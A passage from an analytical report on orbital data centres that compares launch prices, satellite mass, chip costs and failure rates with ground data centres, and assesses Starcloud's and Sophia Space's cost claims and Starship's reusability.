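A much larger sum would come from SLI, an aerospace leasing company, as payment for satellites rather than an investment in Sophia. Cosmic Log's *An unusual $300M deal aims to fund orbital computing* describes a framework under which SLI would buy ten satellites from Sophia, at an average of $30 million each, and lease them to users for fixed monthly or quarterly payments. The arrangement could spare Sophia the cost of owning a fleet, but it needs users willing to commit for years to hardware that has not yet flown.

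The date of the first flight has moved little. In February Sophia expected to fly a complete tile in late 2027 or early 2028, and in April DeMillo said the second half of 2027. According to APSCC (2026), in June the company chose a Nova spacecraft for a 2027 demonstration from Apex, which also supplied the spacecraft for Cowboy's Reason-1. No further change had been reported by early December. The planned start of sales has slipped more clearly. In January DeMillo expected to have products available in 2027, but in July Alkalai told GeekWire they would be available in 2028.

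The most useful result from the flight would be the temperature of four processors running at full power for many orbits. Sophia can learn much of this in a vacuum chamber with cold walls and lamps, but the flight adds heat from the Earth and months of wear. It should also test the design in the cold. A tile can't switch off its radiator, so if it weighs 7 kg, it will at first cool by two or three degrees a minute when its chips go idle in the Earth's shadow. The design includes heaters for the batteries and memory. The 100 watt-hours of storage in the patent application would run a 259-watt tile for 23 minutes. That is just enough for the longest eclipse in a dawn-dusk orbit at 600 km, but other orbits at that altitude can have about 35 minutes of darkness.

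Radiation is a particular concern because a centimetre-thick tile has little room for shielding, and Sophia plans to use orbits between 600 and 1,000 km, where the dose rises with altitude. The company could put small aluminium covers over the chips without adding much weight. A short flight can show how often a processor fails and whether SOOS restarts it and moves its work to the other three, but it can't test five years of accumulated damage.

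The 2027 flight probably won't test how tiles join, because Alkalai described it as a single tile with four GPUs. Joining tiles requires fibre connections that survive launch and a structure that unfolds flat and keeps facing the Sun. In September, Sophia Space (2026) announced a partnership with Redwire, an American space manufacturer whose products include solar arrays that roll out in orbit. The patent application describes the same technique as a possibility for the tiles. Sophia plans to test the whole system on four to six satellites in 2029 and 2030.

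## Whether large orbital data centres can be launched and paid for

Starcloud and Cowboy Space want to compete with data centres on the ground for ordinary AI work, so their large satellites must supply computing at a similar price. Both companies base their case mainly on energy. Sunlight is nearly constant in a dawn-dusk orbit, and a satellite needs no grid connection, land or cooling water. Philip Johnston, Starcloud's chief executive, says in Sequoia Capital's *Greetings, Earthlings* that permits alone can take five to ten years for a new 100 MW power project, particularly in North America. Cowboy cites similar waits for grid connections.

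A data centre on the ground can also avoid the grid by burning gas on site. Forethought points out that xAI opened its Memphis site in 122 days. Gas turbines now have order backlogs of several years, but orbital computing involves a wait too, since Starcloud's first satellite meant to compete on cost, Starcloud-3, isn't due until 2028.

### Starcloud's energy and carbon claims

In a 2025 article about Starcloud, Nvidia repeated the company's forecasts that energy in orbit would cost a tenth as much as on land, even including the cost of launch, and that a data centre there would save ten times as much carbon dioxide over its life.

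Starcloud's white paper, *Why we should train AI in space* (Feilden, Oltean and Johnston, 2024), puts the cost of energy in orbit at 0.2 cents per kilowatt-hour, 22 times less than the US wholesale price of 4.5 cents. It assumes a 40 MW data centre that uses about 3.5 billion kWh over ten years, with $5 million for launch and $2 million for the solar array. Dividing the $7 million total by 3.5 billion kWh gives 0.2 cents.

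The weak point in the paper's cost estimate is its assumption that one rocket could carry all 40 MW, including solar panels and radiators, in 100 tonnes, or 2.5 kg per kilowatt. Starcloud-3 is supposed to weigh 15 kg per kilowatt, six times as much. Elsewhere in the paper, the panels and radiators need about as many launches as the computers, but the cost table omits those launches. Starcloud also now plans for satellites to last five or six years instead of ten. With Starcloud-3's mass, a five-year life and the paper's launch price of $50 per kilogram, the cost rises to about 1.8 cents per kilowatt-hour. The wholesale price is 2.5 times that, compared with 22 times the paper's original figure, and the new figure still excludes the cost of building most of the satellite.

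The white paper has no calculation to support the claimed tenfold carbon saving. In McKinsey's *The case for data centers in space*, Johnston says only that emissions could be "significantly lower" than those of gas-powered data centres. A rough calculation supports him. A Starship burns nearly 1,000 tonnes of methane per launch, which produces about 2,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide. Starcloud hopes to put 10 MW on each rocket, so the launch would emit 0.27 tonnes per kilowatt. A gas power station would emit about 17 tonnes to supply one kilowatt for five years. Even if making the satellite emits several times as much as launching it, a tenfold saving is plausible.

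A carbon saving is much less plausible when the comparison is with a ground data centre that runs on solar or nuclear power, and carbon is only part of the environmental harm. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* cites a US government simulation in which 10,000 tonnes of satellites burned up each year. The aluminium oxide they left behind changed temperatures in the upper atmosphere by about 1.5°C. With Starcloud's full constellation, about 53,000 tonnes of satellites would burn up each year.

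### From launch price to the price of energy

The launch cost of each kilowatt-hour depends on three numbers:

c = mp / (8,760 L)

Here c is the cost in dollars per kilowatt-hour, m the satellite's mass in kilograms per kilowatt, p the launch price per kilogram and L the satellite's life in years. A year has 8,760 hours.

SpaceX's *Smallsat Rideshare Program* lists $350,000 for the first 50 kg and $7,000 for each additional kilogram. The table applies that price and two lower ones to three satellites, each lasting five years. It includes Starlink's v2 mini because that satellite is mass-produced, although it is a communications satellite.

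| Launch price per kg | Starcloud-2 (56 kg/kW) | Starlink v2 mini (21 kg/kW) | Starcloud-3 (15 kg/kW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $7,000 | $8.99 per kWh | $3.28 | $2.40 |
| $500 | 64 cents | 23 cents | 17 cents |
| $200 | 26 cents | 9 cents | 7 cents |

US data centres pay 6 to 25 cents per kilowatt-hour, according to Agüera y Arcas and colleagues. Cooling and other overheads raise this to between 7 and 35 cents for each kilowatt-hour that reaches the computers. Starcloud-3 would therefore match cheap American electricity at $200 per kilogram, but at $500 it could match only expensive electricity. At the rideshare price it has no chance. (A 3-tonne satellite is also too big for an ordinary rideshare slot.)

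Johnston nevertheless puts the break-even launch price at about $500 per kilogram. He compares the satellite with a new solar farm, which needs permitted land, batteries for the night and eight times as many panels. At 15 kg per kilowatt, launch would cost $7,500 per kilowatt, and a solar farm that has to run all night might well cost that much extra to build. But the farm should last at least 20 years, and the satellite only about five. Forethought puts the break-even price against off-grid solar power at about $250 per kilogram. Johnston's factor of eight is also high for a sunny site, where Forethought expects a panel in orbit to produce three to five times as much energy as one on the ground.

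Johnston says in MCJ's *AI Hits a Power Wall. Starcloud Launches Data Centers Into Orbit* (2026) that Starcloud has agreed to supply Crusoe with up to 10 GW from the early 2030s at 3 cents per kilowatt-hour, and that this will "very easily" cover the cost of building and launching the satellites. Five years of sales at that price would bring in $1,314 per kilowatt. At Starcloud-3's mass, launch at $88 per kilogram would use up all of that revenue. The deal makes sense only if launch prices fall far below $500 per kilogram and the satellites become very cheap to build. Johnston later told Sequoia Capital that the 3-cent price comes from a letter of intent, which is usually not binding.

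### Adding the chips

Energy is a small part of the cost of running a GPU. Hashrate Index's *Bitcoin to the Moon* cites Johnston's estimate that a 1 kW Nvidia B200 costs about $30,000. Over five years, that comes to 68 cents for every kilowatt-hour the chip uses, about ten times the price of cheap electricity. Free energy would cut the total cost by less than a tenth.

The next table compares the cost of one kilowatt of computing for five years in orbit and on the ground. For the satellite, a Starcloud-3, it uses the upper end of Johnston's cost estimate of "under $5 million per megawatt". Johnston told McKinsey that buildings and equipment on the ground cost $12–15 million per megawatt. These should last about 20 years, so the table counts a quarter of their cost. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* is the source for electricity and other running costs on the ground.

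| Dollars per kW over five years | Ground | Orbit, $7,000/kg | Orbit, $500/kg | Orbit, $200/kg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 30,000 | 30,000 | 30,000 | 30,000 |
| Electricity or launch | 3,000 | 105,000 | 7,500 | 3,000 |
| Building or satellite | 3,400 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Staff, maintenance and taxes | 1,500 | – | – | – |
| Total | 37,900 | 140,000 | 42,500 | 38,000 |
| Total with failed chips | 37,900 | 181,800 | 47,300 | 41,000 |

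The last row uses Forethought's allowance for failures. If 9% of the chips fail each year, as in a large cluster that Meta runs on the ground, 38% will have failed after five years. Both operators have to buy replacements, but the orbital one also has to launch new satellites to carry them, which adds 38% to its launch and satellite costs.

Including that allowance lowers the break-even launch price for orbit from just below $200 per kilogram to below $50. The table leaves out interest and the cost of carrying customers' data, so the exact figures matter less than the size of the drop.

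Johnston agrees that reliability is critical. He told Sequoia Capital that a chip failure rate even 10% higher than on Earth would "basically wipe out all of the savings from the energy". The H100 on Starcloud-1 had not needed a restart by the time he spoke. But that chip runs only in bursts, partly because the satellite stores its heat in a material that melts as it warms, and one chip is weak evidence about a failure rate of 9% a year.

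CoinMarketCap's *Starcloud Plans To Mine Bitcoin From Orbit This Year* reports that Johnston, in an interview with HyperChange, estimated the cost of Bitcoin-mining chips at only about $1,000 per kilowatt. Using such cheap chips reduces the money lost if a satellite fails, but makes launch the largest cost. At $500 per kilogram, launching a mining chip on a Starcloud-3 would cost 7.5 times as much as the chip, whereas launching a GPU would cost a quarter of the GPU's price. A miner on the ground could buy the chip and run it for five years on electricity at 5 cents per kilowatt-hour for about $3,200, less than half the cost of launching the chip.

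### Google's estimate of $200 per kilogram

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues estimate that launch prices could fall to $200 per kilogram by about 2035. They found that SpaceX's lowest price had dropped by about 20% each time the total mass it had launched doubled. Starting from Falcon Heavy, at $1,800 per kilogram and 400 tonnes launched, the price after n doublings is:

p = 1,800 × 0.8ⁿ

For the price to fall to $200, the total cargo launched would have to double nearly ten times, which means launching about 370,000 more tonnes. That would take 1,800 Starship launches carrying 200 tonnes each, or 180 a year for a decade. With 72% less cargo, the price would still fall to $300.

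At $200 per kilogram, launching a satellite like the Starlink v2 mini would cost about $810 per kilowatt per year, within the $570 to $3,000 that US data centres spend on power for each kilowatt. Heavier satellites would cost up to $7,500. The comparison excludes the cost of the chips and of building the satellite or the data centre. Harper notes in *The $200/kg Threshold* that people sometimes cite the $200 figure as proof that data centres would be cheaper in orbit than on the ground, which Google does not claim.

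SpaceX's prices have not followed the learning curve recently. Its rideshare price has risen 40% from $5,000 per kilogram in 2020, faster than inflation, even though Falcon 9 has flown hundreds of times since then. A rocket company with little competition does not have to pass on its savings, so the learning curve is a better estimate of the price SpaceX could offer than of the price it will charge.

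### Where the cost models disagree

Several groups have modelled the cost of orbital data centres. The mass figures for Forethought and the consulting firms Bain & Company and BCG are calculated from the number of launches or the costs that each gives.

| Estimate | Mass, kg/kW | Launch price today, per kg | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Johnston, Starcloud | 15 | – | Orbit competes at about $500/kg |
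| Agüera y Arcas and colleagues | 21 | $3,600 | Launch is comparable to ground electricity at $200/kg |
| Forethought | About 40 | $1,500 | The whole data centre breaks even at about $100/kg |
| Bain & Company | About 23 | $600 | 50% dearer today; needs $50–100/kg |
| BCG | 20 | $1,500 | 2.5 to 3 times dearer today; 1.1 to 1.2 times with a mature Starship |

The estimates disagree even on the current cost of launch. Bain's figure of $600 per kilogram is probably closer to what a Falcon 9 flight costs SpaceX than to what a customer pays. Next Spaceflight lists the rocket at $74 million for up to 22.8 tonnes, or more than $3,200 per kilogram. Using the list price would make Bain's orbital data centre well over 50% more expensive.

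Satellite mass per kilowatt explains much of the gap between Johnston's and Forethought's estimates. A satellite of 40 kg per kilowatt needs a launch price almost two-thirds lower than one of 15 kg per kilowatt for the same launch cost per kilowatt. Starcloud-3's figure of 15 kg is still a target. If the finished satellite weighs twice as much per kilowatt, Starcloud's break-even launch price will halve.

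An open cost model by Andrew McCalip, who heads research at the space manufacturer Varda, is much more pessimistic. In July 2026 it put the cost of 1 GW for five years at $51.1 billion in orbit and $15.9 billion on the ground, according to TechTarget. The ground figure is too low to include the chips, which would cost about $30 billion at Johnston's price. Adding that amount to both figures reduces the ratio of orbital to ground cost from 3.2 to about 1.8.

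BCG is unusual in expecting data centres in orbit to remain more expensive than those on the ground even if everything goes well. It still forecasts that they will take 10–15% of the AI data-centre market by 2040, because some customers would pay extra to keep sensitive national data off foreign networks or to process data collected in space. The forecast depends on the number of these customers, which is harder to estimate than launch prices.

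Johnston's main reply to critics is that they often use Falcon 9's launch price for a business designed around Starship. That is a fair answer to models that use today's prices, but not to Forethought, Bain or BCG, which all assume that launch gets much cheaper. Johnston accepts that orbit is more expensive today, and told Sequoia Capital that if launch costs don't come down, "we're, like, a terrible business". He told MCJ that Starcloud would probably not be viable if energy on Earth became ten times cheaper, or useful if demand for new data centres dropped sharply. Cowboy's answer to launch prices is to build its own rocket, Big Iron, so that it pays only what a launch costs, not what another company charges.

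All these comparisons assume that a kilowatt in orbit is as useful as one on the ground. For training large models it probably isn't. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* compares 8,000 server racks on the ground with 8,000 satellites flying in formation, by how much data one half of each group can send to the other at once. A typical data-centre network has at least 4,000 clear paths between the halves, one for each rack in the sending half. Satellites linked to their neighbours in a flat grid have about 90, and those in a cube about 400. Johnston expects his satellites to do inference, where each request can run on one satellite, and thinks training will eventually make up less than 1% of AI work.

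### Starship after the November catch

Every forecast of $200 or less depends on a rocket with two reusable stages. On 14 November 2026 SpaceX caught Starship's upper stage for the first time, as it returned from an orbital flight (Jewett, 2026, *SpaceX Catches Starship In Landing After Orbital Flight for First Time*). SpaceX had already caught and reflown the booster, the lower stage.

Forethought's cost table shows why the catch matters. It assumes that a new Starship costs $90 million to build.

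| Use of each rocket | Cost per flight | Payload | Cost per kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both stages used once | $95 million | 200 t | $475 |
| Booster used 10 times, ship once | $41 million | 180 t | $228 |
| Both used 10 times | $14 million | 150 t | $93 |
| Both used 25 times | $7.6 million | 150 t | $51 |

The catch makes the third row possible, but SpaceX still has to fly the same ship repeatedly without expensive repairs. The hardest part is the heat shield, which reaches more than 1,400°C on the way down. Falcon 9 boosters typically fly about 15 times, and the record in May was 33, but they return at much lower speeds than a ship coming back from orbit.

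The number of flights matters as much as their cost. The US aviation regulator's current site approvals allow 145 Starship launches a year, fewer than the 180 in Google's forecast. If Starcloud used all 145, with 50 satellites on each, and replaced its satellites every five years, it could keep about 36,000 in orbit, fewer than half of the 88,000 it has applied for. The regulator may well raise the limit, since the US government is trying to speed up launch approvals.

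Other heavy rockets are years behind. Blue Origin's New Glenn can carry 45 tonnes to low orbit, and a version for more than 70 tonnes might fly in 2027. Forethought says Blue Origin shelved its work on a reusable upper stage in 2025, although Johnston says the company has begun hiring heat-shield engineers. He expects any company starting now to need five to ten years to develop such a stage. China's Long March 9, designed to carry 150 tonnes, should first fly between 2030 and 2033, but American companies probably won't be able to use it. A reusable upper stage is less necessary for Big Iron, because its upper stage would stay in orbit.

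Meanwhile, SpaceX's older rocket, Falcon 9, is flying less often. The rideshare on 1 October was its 110th flight of 2026, a rate of about 147 a year, down from about 165 in 2025. Payload reports that SpaceX is not taking rideshare orders for flights after late 2028 or early 2029. Johnston has said that Starcloud-3 could slip from 2028 to 2029 or 2030, and that Starcloud could keep launching small satellites while Starship is late. Those satellites fly on SpaceX's rideshares, which Starcloud could find hard to book in 2029. SpaceX may be about to end them, in which case Starcloud would need another rocket.

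### SpaceX as carrier and competitor

SpaceX plans to launch its own AI satellites, including Starmind, which is due to carry Nvidia's Kyber Galaxy. Johnston accepts that SpaceX will always have lower costs than Starcloud because it owns the rocket. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues estimate that launches on a Starship whose parts fly ten times would cost SpaceX less than $60 per kilogram, and that customers might pay up to $250 if SpaceX kept its highest estimated profit margin. For a satellite like Starcloud-3, SpaceX would then spend about $900 per kilowatt on its own launches and charge a rival up to $3,750. The difference is about 7% of the total cost of the computing, but almost as much as the ground data centre's electricity bill for five years.

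Johnston says the two companies will serve different customers. He expects SpaceX to run mainly its own work, such as Grok, while Starcloud rents power, cooling and connectivity to companies that bring their own chips. He doubts that OpenAI, Meta, Google or Microsoft would want to depend on SpaceX for computing. If they used Starcloud, they would still depend on SpaceX for launch, though perhaps not for running their software.

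He also points out that SpaceX has launched satellites for OneWeb and Amazon, which compete with Starlink. This is good evidence that SpaceX will carry a rival's satellites when it has spare capacity. But many satellite operators expect a period when Starship is scarce and SpaceX wants as many flights as possible for itself, and the earlier launches are weaker evidence of what it would do then. SpaceX could hold Starcloud back without refusing its business, by giving it a later launch date or charging a higher price.

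### Why small processors can go ahead anyway

Whether a small onboard processor is worth its cost depends on the cost of sending data to the ground, not the price of electricity there. At today's rideshare price, a 2 kg computer adds $14,000 to the cost of a launch. At Kepler's live rate of $10 per gigabyte, it recovers that amount once it has avoided sending 1,400 GB, or 28 batches of 50 GB. Planet's satellites have to fly anyway to take pictures, and Kepler's to relay data, so an Orin module adds very little to the cost of either.

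The same applies to Starcloud's small satellites when they work for other spacecraft. Johnston told Sequoia Capital that these customers pay on the order of a thousand times as much for an hour of GPU time as customers on the ground. If a GPU on the ground rents for $3 an hour, they would pay about $3,000. Launching Starcloud-2 at the rideshare price adds about $9 an hour for each kilowatt, so selling one hour in a hundred would more than cover the launch. Starcloud has not published its prices or how many hours it has sold, but even if Johnston's multiple is ten times too high, this business could pay for its launches without Starship.
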